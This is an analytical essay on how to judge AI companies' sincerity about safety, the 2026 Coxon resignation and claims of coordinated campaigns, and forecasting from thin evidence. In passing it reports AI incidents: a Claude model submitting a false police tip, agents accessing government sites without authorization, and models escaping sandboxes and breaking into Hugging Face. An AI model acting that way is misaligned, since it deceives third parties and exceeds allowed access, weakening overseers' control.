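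Even an insincere company might have published much of this, because website owners can sometimes trace such activity and a company looks worse if somebody else reveals it. OpenAI had also disclosed in September that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, so people were already looking for similar incidents elsewhere.

One incident that Anthropic disclosed is harder to explain as an attempt to announce bad news before others did. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam, so the police might never have learned where it came from. A company that reported only what others were likely to discover could have left it out. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".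 That is a fair complaint about Anthropic's monitoring but weaker evidence about its honesty, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

Anthropic's report was embarrassing and gave lawmakers another reason to regulate, so it is moderate evidence that the company is candid about its failures. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could tell what the company left out. Incident reports required by law are weak evidence of a company's sincerity, because an insincere company would have to file them too.

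### Proposing limits for everyone

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

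Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without these details, the proposal reveals little about OpenAI's intentions, because a company that never intended to slow down could have published it and still objected to every specific limit anyone suggested. But a sincere company might also start with general principles, because it would need its competitors to agree on the details.

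The data that OpenAI had published eight days earlier are better evidence. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and released the company's internal figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that releasing them was a real sacrifice and quoted thanks from Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's thanks carry more weight than an admirer's would because he is a critic of OpenAI who had refused to sign its exit agreement.

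Others were less impressed by Altman's proposal. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) wrote sarcastically, "If only there was someone who could do something about it," since Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace. The remark assumes that OpenAI could slow AI down by itself, which the companies deny.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and the limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity doesn't measure.

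These objections are technical claims that other researchers can check without knowing Kaplan's motives. If a company can improve its models through reinforcement learning without changing their perplexity, the limit has a gap. A reader who distrusts Anthropic may still take the objections as a polite way of rejecting a rival's rule, just as people in conflicts value proposals less when they come from the other side. Kaplan's decision to publish Anthropic's figures is some evidence of sincerity, though perhaps weaker evidence than Pachocki's, because Anthropic would have looked secretive if it had withheld its data after OpenAI released its own.

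### When a cost misleads

Outsiders often can't tell how much a company gave up when it made a sacrifice. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause in training in September came "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it followed a similar pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. But OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that while Altman was discussing a pause, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. Training uses a great deal of computing power, so a pause could free some of it for paying customers. OpenAI may therefore have given up less than it seemed to, though nobody has shown that freeing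 capacity was its reason for pausing.

Anthropic's recent delay in training its next model raises the same problem. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the delay in an essay on November 30. The company had put off training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that this is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was a substantial sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, but a small one if the chips or the data were late anyway.

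This possibility can remove most of a signal's value. Suppose, as before, that half of sincere companies and a tenth of insincere ones would really delay a model for safety. Suppose also that another 30 percent of insincere companies have a model that is late for other reasons and call it a safety delay. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 1.25, and an observer who started at 50 percent should end at 56 percent instead of 83. Outside evaluators who could see a company's training schedule would restore much of the signal's value. Some sacrifices are also harder to fake. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from building more capable models to safety work. Anthropic's own staff would quickly know if this weren't happening.

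Costs can also mislead observers when they fall mainly on competitors. Suppose a new safety rule would cost every AI company $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half of it for a start-up that brings in $40 million. The large company could support the rule out of conviction or to get rid of the start-up, and its support would look the same either way. Similarly, a company that has fallen behind could call for everyone to pause because it needs time to catch up.

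When a large AI company supports a safety rule that would burden smaller competitors, observers can test its motives by checking whether it would still support the rule without that advantage. If it also backs a version that exempts start-ups, or agrees to follow the rule for a year before anyone else has to, it is much less likely to be trying to hold back smaller competitors. If it supports only the version that hurts them, critics have stronger evidence of that motive than the fact that the company profits from its warnings.

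## Suspicions of hidden coordination and the Coxon resignation of 2026

People sometimes suspect that a company's critic who seems to act alone has hidden backers. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, some observers suspected a well-funded campaign, while others saw a frightened researcher. People do sometimes plan things in secret, and public relations firms arrange publicity for a living, so such an allegation isn't absurd in itself. Research on conspiracy theories offers some help in deciding when to believe one.

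### When a theory requires too much distrust

In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher Brian Keeley (1999) defined a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event in terms of a small group acting in secret. Some conspiracy theories are true by that definition, such as the theory that President Nixon's aides conspired to cover up the Watergate burglary. Keeley concluded that no simple feature identifies the unwarranted theories. A theory can contradict the official account and be right. Missing evidence isn't decisive either, because conspirators, unlike the particles physicists study, try to avoid detection.

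Keeley was more critical of how conspiracy theorists use "errant data", meaning facts that the official account does not explain or that contradict it. Even a true account of a complicated event will leave some facts unexplained, because witnesses make mistakes and coincidences happen. Errant data therefore do not always require a better theory, even when they seem to.

Keeley argued that the main problem with conspiracy theories is that believers have to distrust more and more people over time. If investigators find nothing, believers have to suppose that the investigators are part of the plot or have been fooled. If journalists then support the investigators, believers have to distrust the journalists too. Eventually they distrust so many people and institutions that they have little reason to believe anything, including the reports that made them suspicious. Keeley did not say at what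 point distrust becomes excessive, but one can still ask how many people would have to be lying for a theory to be true, and whether that number keeps growing as evidence comes in.

### Big events and knowledgeable skeptics

In *A major event has a major cause*, Leman and Cinnirella (2007) had people read fictional accounts of an attempt to assassinate a president. Readers were more likely to suspect a conspiracy if the president died than if the president survived. This suggests that people expect an event with large consequences to have a large cause.

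The expectation can be reasonable. McCauley and Jacques (1979), who had found a similar pattern, pointed out that people may think a conspiracy is more likely than a lone gunman to succeed. Suppose conspirators kill their target 60 percent of the time and lone gunmen 30 percent. A death is then twice as likely if there was a conspiracy, so someone who gave a conspiracy a 20 percent chance before learning of the death should raise that to 33 percent. The mistake is to become much more certain than that because a lone gunman seems too small a cause.

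Political knowledge doesn't necessarily protect people from conspiracy theories. Miller, Saunders and Farhart (2016), in *Conspiracy Endorsement as Motivated Reasoning*, analyzed surveys about theories that made one American party look bad, such as claims that Barack Obama was born abroad and that George W. Bush's government knew about the September 11 attacks in advance. Among conservatives with little trust in others or in government, those who knew more about politics were more likely to endorse theories that damaged liberals. Knowledgeable liberals were, if anything, less likely than other liberals to endorse theories that damaged conservatives. A Democrat was president at the time, so the difference may partly reflect which side was out of power.

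Knowledge may have this effect because it gives suspicious people more facts to build theories from. Someone who has never heard of the foundations that pay for AI safety research can't suspect them of paying for a resignation. But the effect is a pattern across many people, and a particular well-informed skeptic may be right.

### How quickly a secret leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long a group can keep a secret. If N people know it, and each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, then the probability that it has come out after t years is:

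L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The term (1 − p)^N is the probability that nobody exposes the secret in a given year, so the expression in square brackets is the probability that somebody does. Grimes treats this probability as a yearly rate of exposure. More people and more time both make exposure more likely.

Grimes estimated p, the chance per year that any one person exposes a secret, from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, came from assuming that 30,000 people knew about PRISM and that it took six years to come out. At that rate, a faked Moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure within four years. To keep the chance of exposure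 below 5 percent for five years, a group could have no more than about 2,500 members.

These inputs are weak. All three secrets came out, and p is too high because it leaves out the secrets that didn't, which nobody can count. But the figure of 30,000 for PRISM was roughly the agency's whole staff, and if only 1,000 of them knew about the program, p should be about thirty times higher. Tuskegee was hardly a secret in the usual sense, since the doctors published results in medical journals. The formula also fails in the version where N shrinks as conspirators die, because the probability that the secret has already come out can then fall over time, which is impossible.

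The formula is nearly useless for assessing a suspected public relations campaign. If 50 people had secretly planned Coxon's resignation for three months, the chance of exposure would be 0.005 percent with Grimes's lowest value of p and 0.3 percent with the highest, which came from the FBI case. The absence of a leak would therefore be almost no evidence against such a plan. If 5,000 people had known for a year, the chance would be 2 percent with the lowest value and 51 percent with the highest. Grimes's argument works best against theories that require hundreds of thousands of participants, and nobody has proposed one about Coxon.

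### What Coxon said, and who agreed

Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of text. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of September 8, Pacific time. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

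*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarized a more careful argument than these lines suggest. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

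In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His warning was mainly a forecast, combined with a report of what his colleagues believed, and he did not claim to have uncovered a scandal. Most outsiders could have found similar statements from the companies' heads.

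The posts nevertheless had more than 100 million views within about a day and 169 million by September 13, as paddo recorded. X counts views, not separate people, so the number of readers was smaller. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the posts' reach with the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar criticism of OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million views in two days.

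Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Lichtenberg, two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

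Paddo quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Two people can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about a further fact, such as whether one company's withdrawal would make the world safer, so Paddo goes too far in concluding that the disagreement "was never about the facts". Like other executives' warnings, Amodei's reply could be sincere, or it could be an attempt to keep a critic's admirers on the company's side.

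Dozens of members of Congress called for action, most of them Democrats, according to Ough (2026) in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

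### How long Coxon worked at Anthropic

Coxon worked at Anthropic for about four months. Some reports give a longer figure because he said in his first post that he had spent a combined three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press story gets this right, but Fortune ran it under a headline that said he quit over what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab".

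The best source is Coxon's own account to Axios. He said that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest at six. Those numbers are consistent with each other and with Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, which relays a Business Insider report that he had joined OpenAI in 2023 and spent only "a matter of months" at Anthropic. Some reports put his time there as low as six weeks, but that would leave him more than four months short of vesting, not two.

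Coxon spent three years at two leading AI companies, so a reader who thinks he spent all three at Anthropic will give too much weight to what he says about it. But those years still let him judge how researchers at both companies talk about danger and competition.

### Five explanations of the same posts

Coxon said he acted out of sincere fear. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he had left before any of his equity vested. A writer in Fortune (2026) accepted this as a sign that he was "putting his money where his mouth is", but complained that he hadn't told the public what to do.

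A second explanation concerns why the posts spread. Lichtenberg applied Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. In a related process, an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgment because many others seem to have reached a conclusion. An accident of timing can start either one. Cascades spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 169 million views are no reason to believe him over Sharma.

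A different kind of cascade may have occurred among insiders. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran described how people hide opinions that they expect others to punish. When a few speak up, speaking becomes safer for the next person, and a view that many people already held can seem to appear suddenly. This explanation fits politicians, who had seldom talked about human extinction, better than it fits AI researchers. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so concern about the speed of AI research was already public.

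The third explanation comes from Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects. He thought that Coxon was "acting genuinely and with good intentions" and called the episode "an opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before posting. Lambert also suspected that Coxon had told AI safety groups about his plan in group chats and asked them to share the posts. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. But Lambert believed that nobody involved, including Coxon, had known how far the posts would spread, and that most politicians were simply joining in on a popular issue.

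Others alleged an organized campaign. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first took the story more or less at face value, but in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) he described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry and then chosen his moment to speak, with help from the effective altruism movement. He pointed out that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics, and had reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that funds much work on AI risk. Goertzel conceded that the exact sum was "online gossip" and that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt.

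On September 24, the publication Pirate Wires alleged on X that the public relations firm DEY., which represents many prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces the post. The post cites unnamed sources, one of whom said that DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires added that Coxon had earlier insisted he was not working with any third-party organizations.

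The broadest version of this allegation appeared in the Stanford Review in late October. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) alleged "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. According to the article, they used *Pacing the Frontier*, Coxon's resignation and an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

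Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, gave the fifth explanation. He wrote that the groundwork for a "psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid over a long time, and that Coxon's posts were "just the match that lit the fire". He was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who saw the start of a sophisticated operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". Critics quoted by Ough also suspected a commercial purpose, since fear could excite investors and lead to rules that only large AI companies could afford to follow. The two purposes are hard to reconcile, because a company that hopes to profit from regulation doesn't want its industry regulated into oblivion.

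Coxon answered some of this. According to Gizmodo, he told Time that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because the chief executives had said similar things in public. Wired asked him why his posts had spread when so many similar warnings hadn't. He said it was "basically a question of timing" and mentioned the recent escapes from test environments. His reported denial of working with third parties came before the allegation about DEY., so it doesn't address the details of that allegation.

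### What the size of the reaction shows

Coxon's posts resemble the assassination story in which the president dies. Sharma had done much the same thing in February but got less than a hundredth of the views. If Coxon's posts had got as few views, few people would have asked who was behind them.

A coordinated campaign would have made a huge audience more likely, so the reach of the posts is some evidence of one. The strength of that evidence depends on what else had changed since February. Lichtenberg cites polls showing that most Americans had turned against the data centers that AI companies were building, and state governors from both parties had moved to limit construction over the summer. The news about Hugging Face came in July. Lambert compared the earlier public mood to damp ground on which critics of AI had been striking matches for years, and argued that the ground had dried out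 by September. If so, news of even a solitary resignation had become much more likely to spread.

Thayer also found it suspicious that Coxon had come forward so close to "the most radical piece of AI legislation ever introduced". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sanders had recently proposed a ban on superintelligence, while the Associated Press reported that he had promised to introduce one soon. The dates were close either way, but Wang describes two other AI bills that members of Congress introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The same incidents that led politicians to write bills could have led a researcher to quit. Politicians also don't need instructions to comment at the same time on a story that dominates the news for two days.

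### Weighing the evidence

Five pieces of evidence came up repeatedly in the argument: the advance interview, the quick reposts by safety advocates, the unvested shares, Coxon's earlier ties to safety groups and his colleagues' agreement. The table gives a rough guess at how probable each was under four explanations. In the first three, Coxon believes his warning. He acts alone in the first, gets informal help with publicity in the second, and in the third carries out a plan that an organized network made with him in advance. In the fourth, he doesn't believe the warning and is helping people who would profit from it. The table omits cascades because they could have followed any of the four.

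| Evidence | Sincere, alone | Sincere, informal help | Sincere, organized campaign | Insincere stunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance interview with The Wall Street Journal | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Quick reposts by safety advocates | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leaving before the shares vested | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Earlier ties to safety groups | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Colleagues' public agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

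The interview shows that Coxon prepared. A person acting alone can phone a reporter, but many people who quit only post a message. The interview does little to distinguish informal help from an organized campaign, because both would probably involve a journalist.

Thayer found that accounts belonging to people who fear AI had shared Coxon's posts in the first minutes, when sharing most affects how widely X shows a post. But these people are also the most likely to follow a worried AI researcher and agree with him, so their early reposts are weaker evidence of coordination than they seem. A better test would compare how quickly the same accounts shared Coxon's posts and Sharma's resignation in February. If they were just as quick to share Sharma's, the speed of their reposts can't explain why Coxon's posts got over a hundred times as many views.

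The shares Coxon gave up are the best evidence that he was sincere. Someone who wanted to profit from alarm could have waited two months for them, and the extra time at Anthropic would have made him a more impressive witness. But Coxon has not said how much the shares were worth, and he still owns equity in OpenAI, which could gain value if frightening talk about AI raises the value of AI companies. Fortune overlooked that equity when it said his choice protected him from the charge of standing to make millions.

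Coxon's earlier ties to safety groups would be unsurprising under any of the explanations. A young mathematician worried about AI catastrophe might naturally seek a scholarship from people who share that worry. Investigators can also find a tie to almost anyone if they check enough connections. Suppose they look at 20 facts about a person, such as grants, employers, donations and online accounts, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of leading to the movement by coincidence. They would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one link. Wang links one organizer of *Pacing the Frontier* to effective altruism partly through an account on its forum and a talk given in 2016. Coxon's reported scholarship is a closer tie, but it came four years before he resigned. Goertzel took the scholarship figure from the Capital Research Center, a think tank for which Thayer has written, so the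 scholarship and the reposts may not have been discovered independently.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton would probably have agreed with Coxon if they already shared his fears. Their agreement is harder to explain as part of a stunt to benefit Anthropic, because the company was preparing to go public and one of its senior researchers had just announced that it had no plan for controlling the technology it hoped to build.

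Multiplying the numbers in each column gives the combined effect of all five pieces of evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 40 percent chance that Coxon acted alone, 40 percent for informal help, 10 percent for an organized campaign and 10 percent for a stunt. After the evidence, those chances become 13 percent for Coxon acting alone, 56 percent for informal help, 29 percent for an organized campaign and 2 percent for a stunt. A more suspicious observer might start with 10 percent for Coxon acting alone, 20 percent for informal help, 60 percent for an organized campaign and 10 percent for a stunt. That observer ends with 84 percent for an organized campaign and less than 1 percent for a stunt.

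Both observers end up thinking a stunt is very unlikely, but they still disagree about whether there was an organized campaign. The evidence is only about twice as probable under an organized campaign as under informal help, so each observer's conclusion depends mostly on their prior. The calculation probably overstates the case for coordination because it treats the first two rows as independent, when someone who had arranged an advance interview would be more likely to ask friends to share the posts. The numbers in the table are also my guesses, and changing them can change the result.

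The allegation about DEY. could provide much stronger evidence, depending on when the firm began working with Coxon. If it began before September 8, his reported denial was false and the case for an organized campaign would be much better. If it began afterwards, that would mean little, since a person who becomes famous overnight has good reason to accept help with interview requests. The claim about Soares points to advance knowledge, but it rests on one unnamed source, and a firm that represents many safety advocates will often be booking interviews for one of them. Dated emails or contracts could settle when the firm's work with Coxon began.

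The explanations also differ on Keeley's question of how many people must be lying. Informal help requires nobody to lie, and if DEY. was involved early, perhaps only Coxon lied. An organized campaign like the one Goertzel describes needs more people to keep quiet, but not an implausible number. The broadest version of the psy op theory requires Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Amodei and Cruz all to be taking part or to have been fooled, and Cruz has no obvious reason to help Democrats regulate AI. If each new person who agrees with Coxon counts as another participant, no amount of agreement could count against the theory. Some of the alleged coordination was also public. Wang notes that *Pacing the Frontier* itself named two nonprofits that had helped organize it.

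### Planned, sincere or true

Much of the argument about Coxon failed to separate whether he planned the announcement with others, whether he meant it, and whether the danger is real. Thayer's evidence of planning, for example, led readers to doubt the warning itself. But people also plan how to announce things they believe, as scientists do when they brief journalists before publishing a paper.

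Coxon planned at least some of the publicity, since he gave The Wall Street Journal the story first. It is unclear whether advocacy groups or a public relations firm helped him beforehand. Informal help seems more likely than a scheme that began years earlier, because it explains nearly all the same evidence with fewer assumptions. Jervis warned that outsiders see too much central planning in governments. His warning applies even more to loose movements, because nobody in them can give orders to everyone else.

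Coxon was very probably sincere. Lambert and Goertzel disagree about how organized the episode was, but both accept that he believed what he wrote. Some of the evidence critics used against him supports this. If he was already worried about AI in 2021, he is less likely to have invented the worry in 2026, though his alarm is also weaker evidence about what he saw at work. Goertzel fairly complains that the public heard about a programmer who became frightened by his own work, when the fear may have come first. Proof that DEY. was involved early would damage Coxon's reputation for candor, but it would not show that his fear was fake, because a person can be honest about a danger without being fully open about who is helping to publicize it.

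Neither answer settles whether the warning is true. Part of the warning is that people building AI think it could kill everyone, and Coxon's colleagues were in a good position to confirm that. They confirmed that a substantial group thinks this, though Lambert wasn't sure the group was a majority. Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years, whereas Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, which is much sooner. Paddo confused the two periods by reporting Hubinger's estimate as more than 10 percent "this decade".

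On the separate question of whether AI *will* kill everyone, the colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They work at the same company, read the same research and talk to one another, so when three of them agree, their estimates are far from independent. In Interconnects, Lambert considered the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing. He thought that "religious energy" at the leading companies distorted their employees' forecasts, but granted that many of these employees had repeatedly been right about AI's progress when others doubted it.

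The disagreement depends partly on what happens when AI systems do more of the research needed to build their successors. Coxon feared a race toward systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up some research but people, organizations and the models' own weaknesses keep slowing it down. The disagreement also depends on how to interpret the Hugging Face incident. Lambert took some comfort that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task, though by unexpected means. A reader objected that people will sometimes give AI systems badly specified or malicious instructions, and a system that pursues those just as persistently could do great harm. Who booked Coxon's interviews makes no difference to either dispute, and researchers can investigate both by studying how the models behave and how fast AI research is speeding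 up.

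## How forecasters can reason from thin evidence

Most people who argued about Jacob Coxon's motives began after the posts had spread around the world, when they already knew what they wanted to explain. Forecasters can do better by working in steps and writing down their reasoning before they know how an event turns out. They list the possible explanations, then estimate how common each one is and how likely various pieces of news would be if it were true. They also keep a dated record of the facts and ask questions that someone will eventually be able to answer. Researchers have tested some of these steps, with mixed results.

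To see how the steps fit together, suppose the head of safety at an AI company leaves and neither they nor the company gives a reason.

### Listing rival explanations

The forecaster begins with three explanations: a career move, a dispute over safety, and a conflict with management about something else, such as pay or who runs the team. A fuller list would include illness and misconduct. Making the list takes a minute, but people often stop at the first explanation that fits and then look for evidence to support it.

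Five years after the death penalty experiment with two invented studies, two of its researchers tested a remedy for bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 participants in total, one on judging evidence about a social issue and the other on testing a first impression of someone's personality. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the other conclusion. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both experiments. One likely reason is that biased people usually think they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

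People who hear a suggested number tend to keep their own estimate too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that car experts were less influenced by a suggested price for a used car if they first listed reasons why it might be wrong. The first explanation in the news may also act as an anchor. A forecaster who immediately suspects a safety dispute behind an unexplained departure could ask whether the same silence would seem suspicious if the head of marketing had left.

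### Starting from base rates

A base rate is how often something happens across comparable cases. In 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) points out that the agencies' assessments never mentioned how common such weapons were. About 13 percent of the world's countries had them, and about 17 percent of countries in the Middle East. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a sensible estimate would have been well above 17 percent. But analysts who started from the base rate would have had to ask what evidence justified moving from there to near certainty.

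The base rate for why heads of safety leave is harder to find. Suppose 20 people have left similar jobs, and the reasons are public for eight of them, four of whom left over safety. This shows only that between four and 16 of the 20, or 20 to 80 percent, left over safety. The eight public cases can't be assumed to represent the other 12, because people with a grievance are more likely to explain why they left.

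CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues for using lower and upper limits like these when uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The evidence directly supports a one in six chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as four in six. The lower figure is called "belief" and the upper one "plausibility". A range reflects this kind of evidence better than a single number, but it is harder to score afterwards, because a forecaster can usually avoid being wrong by always giving a range too wide to be useful, such as "20 to 80 percent".

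Our forecaster notes the range but works with single numbers: 60 percent for a career move, 25 percent for a safety dispute and 15 percent for a conflict with management. The safety dispute figure is near the bottom of the range because most of the 12 people who never gave a reason probably had nothing dramatic to say.

Training people to think this way seems to help. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training in four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The training took less than an hour and taught, among other things, how to base a forecast on a class of similar cases. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

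The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome, so lower is better. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, if the event happens and 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28, if it doesn't. A 50 percent forecast always scores 0.5. Trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 percent better than untrained ones.

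This is a good result for an hour of training, and random assignment makes the evidence stronger than most in this field. But the module taught several principles at once, and the researchers could not tell which helped. Learning to use base rates may account for most of the improvement or very little of it. The questions also had clear answers within months, which is rarely true of questions about why someone left a company.

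### Writing likelihoods before the news arrives

Before anything else happens, the forecaster writes down how likely two weeks of silence would be under each explanation. The probability of silence is 0.5 for someone changing jobs, who may be waiting for the new employer to announce it. It is 0.4 for someone who left over safety, who has more reason to speak but may be prevented by a contract. It is 0.7 for someone who fell out with management, who may still be negotiating the terms of leaving. The forecaster also estimates how likely two colleagues from the safety team are to leave soon afterwards.

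To update, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the likelihood of the evidence under that explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all three. After two weeks of silence, the products are 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. They add up to 0.505, so the chance of a career move is 0.30 / 0.505, or 59 percent.

| | Career move | Safety dispute | Conflict with management |
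|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Likelihood of two weeks of silence | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Probability after the silence | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Likelihood that two colleagues then leave | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Probability after the departures | 25% | 49% | 26% |

The silence changed the probabilities little because people often stay silent in all three situations, and its highest likelihood is less than twice its lowest. The departures changed them a great deal because they are six times as likely after a safety dispute as after a career move. The departures were improbable even after a safety dispute, but only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the result.

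The result still depends on the starting estimate. If the other two explanations are kept in the same proportion to each other, a forecaster who starts at the bottom of the range, with 20 percent for a safety dispute, would end at 42 percent, and one who starts at the top, with 80 percent, would end at 92 percent. These forecasters can at least see that they agree about the news but disagree about the base rate, so they know what to investigate.

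The calculation also depends on how the three departures are connected. The likelihoods in the table are for both colleagues leaving as a single event. A forecaster who applied them once for each colleague would put the probability of a safety dispute at 74 percent, which would be wrong because the two colleagues probably left for related reasons.

The two later departures may also share an innocent cause with the first. Suppose the head of safety is starting a company and has hired both colleagues. If people who leave for new ventures often bring colleagues with them, the likelihood of the two departures after a career move might be 0.25 instead of 0.05. The probabilities are then 62 percent for a career move, 25 percent for a safety dispute and 13 percent for a conflict with management, almost the same as the forecaster's starting probabilities. A forecaster should therefore find out where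 the colleagues went before giving their departures much weight.

There is some evidence that spelling out probabilities in this way improves reasoning. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes a test of software that helps small groups map the links between causes and evidence and assign a probability to each. The groups did much better on three reasoning problems than individuals using ordinary tools. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of working in a group, and the software's developers also wrote the problems.

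### A popular method that did poorly

Intelligence agencies often teach a simpler method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. They choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. ACH is supposed to stop people from collecting support for the hypothesis they already favor.

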